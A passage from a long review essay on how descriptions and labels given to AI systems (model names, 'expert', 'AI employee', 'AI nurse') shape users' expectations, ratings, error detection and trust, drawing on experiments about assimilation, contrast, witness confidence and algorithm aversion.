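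The result also exposes a weakness in the formula, in which a change in expectations has the same effect on the rating at every level of performance. With a − c at −0.3, raising E from 6 to 9 lowers the rating by 0.9 points whether P is 8 or 5. If the expert label lowers ratings mainly when replies are poor, contrast must grow stronger once performance falls below expectations. People would then punish a shortfall more than they reward a surplus of the same size.

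In *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions* (2021), Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney studied what happens when companies pass a chatbot off as a person. According to a summary by Bauer College, the business school where Grimes works, people expected more of a conversation partner if they thought it was human. Expectations affected people's evaluations more when they were violated than when they were met, and people who started with low expectations reacted less to a poor performance. Better conversation still earned better ratings.

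Calling an agent human is different from calling it an expert, but it may carry a similar risk. In an experiment at Penn State, 141 people imagined shopping for a digital camera for a friend and chatted with an online shop's agent. Presenting the agent as humanlike raised their expectations and made them more disappointed when it was unresponsive.

Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016) looked for this extra penalty and did not find it. In *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory to communication with and judgments about embodied agents*, they had people make decisions with animated characters. People judged an unexpectedly bad partner no more harshly than one they had expected to be bad. In this study, too, the surprises that affected people's judgments were the pleasant ones.

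Lew and Walther (2023) question whether expectations about chatbots are the right explanation. They varied how relevant an online shop's replies were, how quickly they came and whether the customer thought a human or a chatbot had sent them. Quick, relevant replies made the sender most credible in both cases. Lew and Walther think this fits better with people applying the ordinary rules of conversation to whoever is answering. If so, a generic reply breaks a rule under any label, and the label only increases the damage or slightly reduces it. That is compatible with what Rheu and colleagues found, but it would mean that the reply matters more than the label.

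### Real models under false descriptions

Khadpe's hidden workers always performed at a human level. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the system as well as its description. They used three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Within each family, they paired every model with every description, so a participant might use GPT-3.5 after reading that it was GPT-5, or the reverse. They assigned nine people to each of the 18 combinations. Of the 162 participants, 54 got the model they had read about, 54 got a weaker one (oversold) and 54 got a stronger one (undersold).

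The description was a web page with the model's name, release year and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of related models. Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an office-furniture dealer about a sales job, and turning strings of letters into funny phrases ("YOLD" became "Your Orientation Lacks Direction"). The best entry for each task won $10.

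Before they started, people in the oversold group rated the model's usefulness and ease of use at an average of 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.96 in the undersold group. For perceived intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. The average ratings from people who had read an accurate description fell between those of the other two groups on both measures.

According to one sentence in the methods section, participants answered this questionnaire before seeing the web page, in which case the page could not have caused the differences. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper is written as if people had already seen the page, and a gap in perceived intelligence this large would occur in about one in a thousand experiments if the description had no effect.

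After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its opinion and the undersold group had raised it. Opinions changed more when the description was more exaggerated. The gap between the groups narrowed, but the oversold group still thought more highly of its model. Even people given an accurate description ended up slightly less impressed than they had been at the start.

A user who expected 9 and got 6 lowers their rating in both rows of the table above, so the downward correction is not evidence for contrast over assimilation. The gap that remains between the oversold and undersold groups favors assimilation, and may understate its effect. No description could exaggerate the two best models, so nobody in the oversold group had one, and nobody in the undersold group had one of the two weakest. The oversold group therefore used worse models on average but still ended with the better opinion.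 How much better is unclear, because Morabito and colleagues give each group's average rating before use but not after, and report no test of the final gap.

The description made no measurable difference to the quality of what people produced. Its standardized effect was 0.14, which could have been chance, compared with 0.44 for using a stronger model. Stronger models improved the job messages and the funny phrases but not the pictures, which were all made with the same image generator.

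However, GPT-5 did the scoring, and human raters agreed with it only weakly on the two tasks where the models differed (correlations of 0.17 for the messages and 0.16 for the phrases). The humans hardly agreed with each other either (0.28 and 0.23), which is unsurprising because humor is subjective. The finding that quality depended on the model is therefore plausible, but it rests on a rough measure.

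That roughness also affects the claim in the paper's title. Morabito and colleagues found that the quality of participants' work did not predict a change in their opinion of the model. The predictors were whether participants felt the model had met their expectations and how much more capable they felt of doing the tasks with it. The researchers concluded that users rate the pitch rather than the product. But random error in the quality measure weakens its link to anything else. And people who say a model exceeded their expectations will nearly always have raised their opinion of it, so that link is almost true by definition. The link with people's confidence in their own ability is more informative.

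Descriptions also changed how people worked, most clearly on the funny phrases. People who thought they had a top model sent more and shorter messages, as if repeating an order until it worked. Those who thought they had a weak one wrote longer messages and built on its suggestions. The oversold group's final phrases were also closer to the model's wording, scoring 0.32 for text similarity against 0.17 for the undersold group. They apparently accepted more of its output, which matters a great deal if that output contains errors. The phrases always came last, so the effect may have been clearest there because it grew over time, rather than because the task gave people more freedom.

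*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) also supports assimilation. In two experiments with a total sample of 1,260, the researchers raised or lowered expectations with a short statement, then asked for judgments of suggestions. Higher expectations led to better scores for suggestions of equal quality, and scores shifted more when the mismatch between expectation and quality was larger. Language models acting as judges showed the same bias, so a company can't avoid it by replacing its human raters with software.

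### Motives, job titles and human-sounding words

Some descriptions concern an AI's motives rather than its ability. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues told each of 310 people either that a mental health companion cared about them, that it had no motives or that it would try to manipulate them. Participants then talked to it for about half an hour. Half of them used a program based on GPT-3, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

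People were most likely to believe the kind description. Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that 88% of those told the companion cared thought that it did, and 79% of those told it had no motives accepted this, but only 44% of those given the sinister description believed it. People given the kind description also rated the companion as more effective at giving mental health advice. This is another example of assimilation, and the effect was stronger for the GPT-3 version.

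People who thought the companion cared also wrote to it more positively, and it answered more positively in turn, while suspicion had the opposite effect. Both effects grew as the conversation continued. Everyone used the same program, but after a few minutes it was performing differently for different people. In the formula's terms, E had changed P. People who seem to be judging the companion generously may therefore partly be judging a nicer conversation accurately. Khadpe's team largely avoided this problem by telling the hidden workers to stay neutral, and found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used.

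Critics of AI marketing often worry about subtler wording, such as claims that a model "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing a machine in such human terms changes readers' minds. They collected explanatory articles about language models and about recommendation systems and prepared two versions of each. Some readers were told that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody fully understood the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group read unedited articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. The researchers kept 815 of the 900 responses, all from people who had passed a reading test.

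Readers answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers compared the changes using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no difference between human-sounding and plain wording on 12 of 13 measures, and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. After reading the articles on danger, people did take a more negative view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favor of a change, and had less confidence in safety testing.

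Some of the measures concerned blame. For example, participants read that a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours, then ranked how responsible the user, the developer and the AI were. Human-sounding wording did not noticeably change the ranking. This is evidence against the Brookings argument that such wording shifts blame away from companies, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a single reading session can't show the effects of years of exposure. The participants also didn't use a system or suffer from its mistakes.

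The null result is also less relevant to authority than it may seem, because writing that a model "thinks" does not imply that it thinks well, and both versions of each article described the same abilities. Hou and colleagues suspect that readers respond more to a text's substance than to its style. The description pages that Morabito's team used contained such substance, with scores and a ranking.

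A professional title can also fail to raise expectations. In research covered by PsyPost, people read advice about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or a general-purpose chatbot. They trusted the AI nurse no more than the chatbot, perhaps because they paid more attention to the word "AI" than to "nurse". *Label Effects (2026)* found that people trusted the same text more when it was labeled as human rather than AI, and eye-tracking showed that they relied heavily on the label. A title that doesn't change expectations can't produce assimilation or contrast, so any experiment on authority has to check first that the title changed them.

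People may be more forgiving of a system's mistakes when it seems human. In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that people regard minor errors as normal in a humanlike agent because humans make them too, so they spend less effort looking for a cause and are less likely to react badly. Their two experiments generally supported this. The letdown at Penn State, which seems to contradict this finding, involved a different kind of failure. People expect a shop assistant to make occasional mistakes, but not to ignore what they are asking.

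### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | What the description varied | What people then met | Better verdict under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues | Competence implied by a metaphor | Good help with travel plans | The humbler description |
| Rheu and colleagues | Expert or non-expert | Generic emotional support | The humbler description |
| Morabito and colleagues | Strength of the model | Creative work with strong and weak models | The grander description |
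| Sun and colleagues | High or low expectations | Suggestions of equal quality | The grander description |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Motives | Supportive conversation | The kinder description |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-sounding or plain wording | Articles, but no system | Neither |

People know what to expect from roles such as "toddler" and "trained professional," but the gap between "GPT-4" and "GPT-5" is much harder to picture for someone who doesn't follow the industry. It also produced a smaller difference in expectations. Khadpe's metaphors moved predicted usability by 0.69 on a five-point scale, while Morabito's pages moved predicted usefulness and ease of use by 0.25. With so small a difference, users may never notice a discrepancy between what they expected and what they got, and contrast depends on their noticing one. Users have no way to check whether a program cares,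 so assimilation happens easily when a program is described as caring.

The measured outcomes also differ. Perceived intelligence is close to what Morabito's description page had just told people, so some of them may have repeated it. People deciding whether to keep using a service have more reason to ask whether it was better or worse than promised. The same user could, without contradiction, think an oversold system is clever and not want to use it again.

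The biggest limitation is that none of the six studies in the table planted a factual error in a system's answers and then measured how people judged it. Khadpe's workers sometimes lacked information, and Rheu's bot was bland. Morabito's weaker models produced duller messages and sillier phrases, but a phrase made from "YOLD" can hardly be false. The studies measured satisfaction with mediocre or good service, so their findings bear on the claim that authority lowers tolerance of error only if people react to a false statement as they do to a dull one, which seems unlikely for medical or legal advice.

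An experiment could settle the question by fixing the system's answers in advance, so that users' friendliness or suspicion could not change them. It would describe the source as an expert, as a beginner or not at all, and ask participants how many mistakes they expected. Some participants would see only correct answers, others a few wrong ones, and others many. The prediction is that ratings would fall more steeply under the expert label as errors increased. If the label lowered ratings by the same amount at every error rate, that would show only that people dislike the label.

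The researchers would also have to point out each error to half of the participants. Otherwise a mild reaction to the expert might only mean that nobody had checked its answers, which is a separate effect of labels. Those participants could then rate the seriousness of each error before rating the system overall. If assimilation occurs, the same error should seem less serious coming from the expert. If contrast occurs, people should judge the error about equally serious under both labels but still rate the expert lower. Asking both questions would begin to separate a from c, which the overall rating alone cannot do.

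Such a study would need many more participants than the 20 per description in Khadpe's second experiment, because a difference between two slopes is much harder to detect than a difference between two averages. It should also end with a real choice, such as whether to use the system again for a task with money at stake, because people have not predicted their own patience well.

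## How labels change whether errors are noticed

A system can look well tolerated just because few people notice its errors, as with the invented Housing Law Adviser. A label can cause this by discouraging people from checking the system's answers.

Suppose users receive 100 wrong answers, notice 40 of them and complain about half of those they notice, making 20 complaints. If a grander label leads them to notice only 30, complaints fall to 15, although users are no more forgiving of the errors they notice. Even if they became harsher and complained about 60% of those 30 errors, there would be 18 complaints, still fewer than before.

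Few researchers have measured whether people notice errors. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to the chatbots that organizations offer to customers, patients and staff. They distinguish skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Skeptical people don't always check an answer, and checking doesn't always reveal the error. Of the 18 studies in the review's table, two examined skepticism and six examined verification, while nearly all measured reliance. Satisfaction is a poor measure of any of these. In one experiment, people enjoyed searching with a language model more than conventional search even when they made less accurate decisions with it.

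There is also little evidence on why and how everyday users check AI output, according to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). The best experiments on labels and checking involve professionals whose job includes reviewing other people's work.

### An AI tool or an AI employee

Some companies now give their AI agents names, job descriptions and a place on the organizational chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on such a chart. The team, from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group, then tested whether calling an AI an employee changes how well managers review its work.

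About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget reports. The researchers had put errors in every document. One group of managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on their department's organizational chart. A third group read much the same about Alex, a human employee.

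Across all managers, neither the AI employee label nor the human employee label measurably changed the quality of the review. Managers in the tool group caught 41% of the errors. The AI employee label changed that by less than half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about four points either way, so a large average effect is unlikely.

The effect appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on a chart. Each cell in the table shows the average under the tool label, followed by that average plus the estimated effect of the AI employee label.

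| | All managers | Managers whose firms list AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors they caught | 41% → 41% | 37% → 30% |
| Share of their flags that marked a real error | 70% → 68% | 70% → 62% |
| Asked for another reviewer at a possible cost | 46% → 48% | 50% → 72% |
| Responsibility they gave themselves | 59% → 58% | 51% → 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 14% → 17% | 19% → 27% |

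Accounts of the experiment give two different figures for the drop in error detection. Wiles and colleagues report a 16% drop in F1, from 0.44 to 0.37. F1 combines recall, the share of errors caught, with precision, the share of flags that marked a real error. According to BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* that participants caught 18% fewer errors. That is close to the fall in recall alone, from 37% to 30%, which works out at 19%.

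In a set of documents with 50 errors, managers would miss about 32 at a recall of 37% and 35 at a recall of 30%. The label therefore accounts for three or four of the 35 misses. The managers were experienced and knew that their task was to review the documents, though they were under time pressure.

Managers' opinions of their own diligence did not indicate how well they noticed errors. In the survey, 66% of managers at firms with AI agents on the organizational chart agreed that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of managers at other firms.

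### How far to trust the subgroup result

Press coverage has made the finding sound broader than it is. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) and *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describe the effect as if it held for all the managers in the study, as does BCG's summary.

The subgroup was small, with about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label, if its members returned for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else. Researchers who find no overall effect can often find one by dividing up their sample, so it matters whether they chose the division in advance. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcome measures before the experiment, but they do not state in their draft whether they also registered the split by organizational chart. Their reason for the split is that the word "employee" should mean more to managers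 whose companies already treat AI as one, while other managers may dismiss it as empty talk.

The statistical evidence is stronger for some outcomes than for others. If the label had the same effect at both kinds of firm, a difference as large as the one in F1 would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. The figure is less than one in a hundred for requests for another reviewer, and six or seven in a hundred for the shifts in responsibility, where the evidence is weakest.

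The researchers could assign labels at random but not employers, so differences between companies, as well as chance, could explain the pattern. Companies that list AI agents tend to be larger, and their managers use AI more often. Wiles and colleagues checked whether heavy AI use, company size or working in the technology industry produced the same pattern, and none did. These three explanations are therefore less likely, but some other difference between the companies could still be responsible.

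The introductions differed in more than the job title. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, which is a reason to be careful, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. But Alex, the human employee, had also been there for six months, and managers at these firms reviewed Alex's work at least as well as the tool's, so familiarity alone seems an unlikely explanation. The draft's figures for the full sample do not support Krass's claim, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, that managers scrutinized human work most closely.

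A second version of the paper appeared in July 2026 and still gave the 16% figure, as reported in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. It described the same experiment rather than a repeat with new managers. The result is plausible, but it needs a replication with far more people from companies that include AI on their organization charts.

### Checking less while asking for more review

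Wiles told HCAMag that managers relaxed because they felt they had delegated the work, rather than because they thought an AI employee would be more accurate than a tool. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it themselves, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may eventually blame Steve. Managers given an AI employee apparently felt that the work was "already not my job".

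The way managers divided responsibility fits this account. Managers in the subgroup were asked to distribute 100 points among those accountable for the documents. They gave themselves 9 fewer points and the AI 8 more when they believed ALEX-3 was the author. Other people may not accept that division, since *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that a person who works with an AI may be seen as more responsible.

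Requests for another reviewer rose by 22 percentage points, or 44%. Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, described this to Rogelberg as "passing the buck". But the researchers had tied a reward to the decision: managers who asked for another reviewer gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. When asking carried no penalty, nearly everyone asked. Since managers at these firms caught only about a third of the errors on average, most were right to ask. When the AI was labeled an employee, managers made the choice the rewards favored about 17 percentage points more often, partly because they had missed more errors and so had better reason to want help.

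Whether the AI employee label lets more errors through than the tool label depends on how many the second reviewer finds. Half of the managers ask for a second review under the tool label, and 72% ask under the AI employee label. If the second reviewer finds 37% of the remaining errors, about 26 of 50 get through on average under either label. The extra reviews then make up for the weaker first check, but they take up a colleague's time. The errors that one person misses are probably harder to find, though. If the second reviewer finds only 20% of them, about 28 errors get through under the tool label and 30 under the AI employee label. The experiment stopped before any second review, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

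### Teachers and a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found an effect that did not depend on selecting a subgroup of people. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that the grade came from a colleague, and others that it came from an algorithmic grading system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For about half of the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grades.

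When the proposed grade was three points too harsh, teachers' own grades ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had made the proposal, and 1.59 if they thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22% of the figure for a colleague, compared with 14% before the adjustment. Teachers corrected roughly half of the error under both labels. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference.

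Despite the paper's title, these teachers may have noticed the AI's errors. The checklist made the fair grade easy to work out, and Goulas and colleagues say they designed it that way to isolate reluctance to overrule the AI. But a teacher who never adds up the correct answers can enter the same grade as one who does and still defers to the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a teacher failed to notice the error or tolerated it.

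The teachers deferred even though they were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5). The label effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those most confident with technology, though the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their counterparts. People who know the technology well may not be the best at checking it.

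Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to perceived ability. They argue that teachers let a harsh grade stand because harshness made the algorithm seem competent. Their evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a human colleague even when its grade was harsh, so it seems unlikely that they deferred to it because they thought it was more competent. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. There is better evidence that teachers treated harsh and lenient errors differently. This suggests that how much an AI label protects a mistake depends on the kind of mistake, and that an overly strict grade can be mistaken for high standards.

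### Job titles and the "AI nurse"

Companies give very similar products different titles. *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) mentions two therapy chatbots with nearly identical functions, one sold as a "coach" and the other as a "psychologist". In medicine, one company offers a "Medical Assistant" and another an "AI Doctor".

Yanit tested job titles for AI systems in experiments with about 300 people each. For everyday tasks and tutoring, people were more willing to use an AI with a senior title, such as "manager" or "teacher", than one called an assistant. For managing credit, which people considered the most critical of the tasks, they were more willing to use the assistant. Yanit argues that people who feel vulnerable look for a helper and resent a machine that seems to outrank them.

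People's willingness to use a system determines who encounters its errors, though it is separate from their willingness to check it. A "teacher" that attracts students will give its wrong explanations to people who will struggle to recognize them. In credit management, a grand title might keep some people from using the system, so they would not encounter its errors.

Calling an AI a nurse did not make people trust it more than a general-purpose chatbot. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested this in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* with 1,502 American adults, who read conversations about diet and cholesterol, chest discomfort, and egg freezing. Averaged over the cholesterol and chest discomfort conversations, the human nurse's advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21, according to Dolan. The small difference between the two AI systems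 could easily be due to chance. The researchers removed anyone who failed to identify the source correctly, so inattention can't explain the result.

The content of the advice affected scores more than which AI had supposedly given it. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46, while accurate but surprising advice scored 3.12, and the gap was wider for chest discomfort than for diet. Readers are therefore likely to miss a hallucination that fits what they already believe, whatever title the AI is given, and may distrust a correct answer that surprises them. Landrum cautioned that the experiment did not test whether people can tell right medical advice from wrong, so it does not measure d.

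The title may still influence some people. Participants who were more skeptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. The researchers consider this finding exploratory and are testing it again.

### Employees and experts

Calling software an "employee" puts the user in a different position from calling it an "expert", though both labels seem to raise its status. A manager outranks an employee and has to approve its work, whereas people consult an expert because they assume the expert knows more than they do. If an expert label makes people check less, it presumably does so by raising their confidence, which should also make them see less need for a second opinion. The managers who thought they were supervising ALEX-3 asked for more second opinions, so their 7-point drop can't be used to estimate the effect of labels like "medical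 expert" or "scientific model".

Two findings probably carry over. Reviewers can check identical work less carefully just because of its label, even when their only task is to find errors. A label also seems to need support from the organization using it. "AI employee" had an effect only where a company had already listed AI on its organizational chart, and "nurse" had little effect without a hospital's backing. Institutional backing may therefore matter more than a title, though Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how an organization's branding affects users' judgment.

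An institutional voice can make people more likely to notice a chatbot's errors, contrary to what critics of authoritative framing would expect. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) describes a study in which 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, compared four WhatsApp chatbots that gave identical health content. One was neutral, one described what other health workers usually do, one told stories about them, and one used the formal voice of the health department. The workers liked the official one least. Its bureaucratic tone prompted them to pause, cross-check the advice and resist what seemed inconsistent, and they were better at telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice, especially in unclear cases.

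Sixty-one health workers in one region are not enough to overturn the concern about authority. These workers are also more used to questioning instructions from above than most chatbot users, because their job requires them to weigh official rules against what families will accept. Someone asking a "Housing Law Adviser" about a notice period has no such practice. The workers liked the chatbot that told stories about fellow health workers best, and they often trusted it even when its advice was wrong.

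## How a noticed error is judged in human experts and in machines

Someone who notices a mistake still has to decide how much to hold it against the source. Psychologists first studied that decision in cases where the source was a human witness or adviser, and their results help explain how people respond when the source is a machine.

### The cost of misplaced confidence

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had people judge two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one less so. People found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. They then found the less confident witness more credible, as The Psychologist recounts. The mistake had no bearing on the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure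 and wrong, which made the rest of his testimony doubtful.

People seem to use confidence as a guide to accuracy only until they have a better one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued that people ultimately judge a source by its calibration, the match between how sure it is and how often it is right, and by whether it had good grounds for its belief. Pozzi and Mazzarella tested the role of good grounds with 217 people in *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023). Two witnesses identified the same passenger in a car, one of them confidently. In one experiment both were wrong but had a good excuse, because the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the other experiment both were right, but camera footage showed that the passenger had kept his back to them the whole time, so they must have guessed.

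| Share who believed the confident witness | At first | After learning whether he was right | After learning what he could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a good excuse | 63% | 22% | 63% |
| Right, by luck | 65% | 74% | 49% |

The excuse did not fully restore the first witness's credibility score, which fell from 4.38 out of 6 to 2.67 and then recovered to 4.07. The lucky witness's score dropped from 4.79 to 3.43 once people knew he had been guessing, although everything he said was true. A language model that states a birthday without any basis is much like the lucky witness. Users can rarely tell when a model is guessing, so they can seldom mark it down for a lucky answer.

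*Confidence as an expression of commitment*, by Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, explains why listeners penalize confident speakers more for being wrong. Someone who says the key "must" be in the closet has more to lose than someone who says it "might" be. Listeners know this, so they have a reason to believe the confident speaker, who presumably wouldn't take the risk without good evidence. But this works only if listeners do penalize speakers for being wrong. Otherwise anyone could sound certain without risk, and listeners would have no reason to trust a confident speaker more.

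In three experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, two people gave the same advice, one confidently and one not. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but once the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the less confident adviser more. Vullioud and colleagues also compared confidence with competence. Some participants followed the more confident of two advisers, and others followed the more competent of two. When the advice turned out to be bad, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one.

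Presenting a system as an authority may not always make people less tolerant of its errors. An expert title is a claim about competence, so a system that people follow because of its standing might lose less trust after a mistake than one they follow because it sounds confident. However, a human expert's reputation usually rests on the judgment of others, such as examiners or former clients. A company that calls its own product an expert is vouching for itself, which is closer to a confident assertion and may lead to the same loss of trust when the product makes a mistake.

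### Confidence that nobody can check

People can also look confident without claiming anything. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people to choose a partner for a test of reading emotions in faces. The pair's joint score would affect the participant's chances in a $50 draw. Some participants read statements from two candidates, one confident of having done "excellent" in a practice round and the other thinking he had probably scored below average. Others watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. One sprawled with his arms across the neighboring chairs, and the other leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly.

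Just over two-thirds picked the confident man in both versions. They then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among those who had read the statements but stayed at 67% among those who had watched the videos. The results were similar with a different task and with female candidates.

In the ratings behind these choices, which used a six-point scale, the confident candidate who boasted in writing dropped by 1.59 points and the one who sprawled dropped by 1.30, which isn't a large difference. The cautious candidates differed more. The one who had predicted a poor score kept his rating of 3.19, since the news proved him right, while the one who only looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45.

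Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. Nobody can tell whether a loud voice means the speaker is 60% or 95% sure, so it is hard to prove the speaker overconfident. When the researchers clearly tied a confident manner to a claim that could be proved false, the manner hurt the speaker too. If people treat software the same way, an authoritative style should hurt a company less than an authoritative promise when the software errs. Scholarly prose and an encyclopedia layout suggest reliability without stating a figure, whereas critics can test an advertised accuracy of 98%.

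An adviser also doesn't need to claim certainty to be persuasive. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't object to uncertain advice, such as a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

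In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) attached confidence intervals to an adviser's estimates. In all but one of them, people became more willing to use the adviser's forecast instead of their own, though the increase was not always statistically reliable. Intervals and probabilities also limit how much a bad outcome discredits an adviser. One dry day doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong to give rain a 70% chance, though a long run of dry days after such forecasts would.

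### The expectation of perfect automation

Research on machine errors started with the observation that people stop using good machines. In 2003 Dzindolet and colleagues published three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when this wasn't warranted.

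Dzindolet's group suggested that people expect automation to be close to perfect, so that its errors are conspicuous and easy to remember. They expect other people to slip up now and then. A little arithmetic shows how much difference such an expectation can make. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 95% chance that her adviser is sound and a 5% chance that it is faulty. A faulty adviser, human or machine, gets 30% of answers wrong. She believes that a sound human gets 10% wrong and a sound machine only 1%. After one error, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the adviser is sound as

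P(sound | error) = 0.95 · s / (0.95 · s + 0.05 · 0.30)

where s is the error rate of a sound adviser. For the human, s is 0.10 and the answer is 86%. For the machine, s is 0.01 and the answer is 39%.

| | Errors Maria expects at first | Errors she expects after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 11% | 13% |
| Machine | 2.5% | 19% |

A single mistake is enough to make the machine look worse than the human. Maria hasn't reasoned badly. Her mistake, if she made one, was to believe at the start that a sound machine is wrong only once in a hundred answers. Ordinary learning produces this contrast, which suggests that customers learn much more from a machine's first visible error when the company has advertised it as nearly perfect. A harsher reaction to a machine's error is therefore not by itself evidence of prejudice against machines.

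### Algorithm aversion

People can even give up a machine that is still better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In five studies, they had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course or how many airline passengers American states would have. Participants first saw how a statistical model performed, how a human performed, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's.

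People who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The model was more accurate in all five studies, and in some the human errors were nearly twice as large. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. Participants also thought that humans were better at learning from their mistakes, which would make a human's past errors less useful for predicting future ones.

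Maria's arithmetic could justify a lower opinion of the model, but not choosing a forecaster that one has just watched do worse. People may have chosen the human partly because that human was usually the participant, and people like to rely on their own judgment. The aversion isn't universal. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) mentions an older experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. A busy operator may be unwilling to give up the monitor because they would then have to watch the engine themselves, whereas giving up a forecasting model takes one decision.

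### Expert machines and expert people

In the first of two experiments published in 2007, Madhavan and Wiegmann had people read descriptions of advisers who were either human or automated, and either experts or novices. People expected the automated advisers to be more reliable than the human ones at both levels of expertise. They also trusted an automated novice more than a human novice, but they trusted a human expert more than an automated expert.

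In the second experiment, people screened luggage with the help of one of these advisers, whose advice was correct either 90% or 70% of the time. They followed the automated novice more than the human novice at both accuracy levels. With the experts, accuracy mattered, and at 70% the automated expert's errors made people follow it less than they followed the human expert.

An expert machine that erred often therefore did badly, as one would expect if authoritative framing lowers tolerance. The penalty appeared only with the less accurate adviser, much as the "expert" label hurt Rheu and colleagues' chatbot only when its replies were generic. But Madhavan and Wiegmann compared an expert machine with an expert human, so their result doesn't show that people would have been more patient with the same machine if it had a humbler title. Participants' trust ratings also stayed higher for automation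 than for humans throughout, even where participants had become less willing to follow its advice, so measuring trust alone would have missed the penalty.

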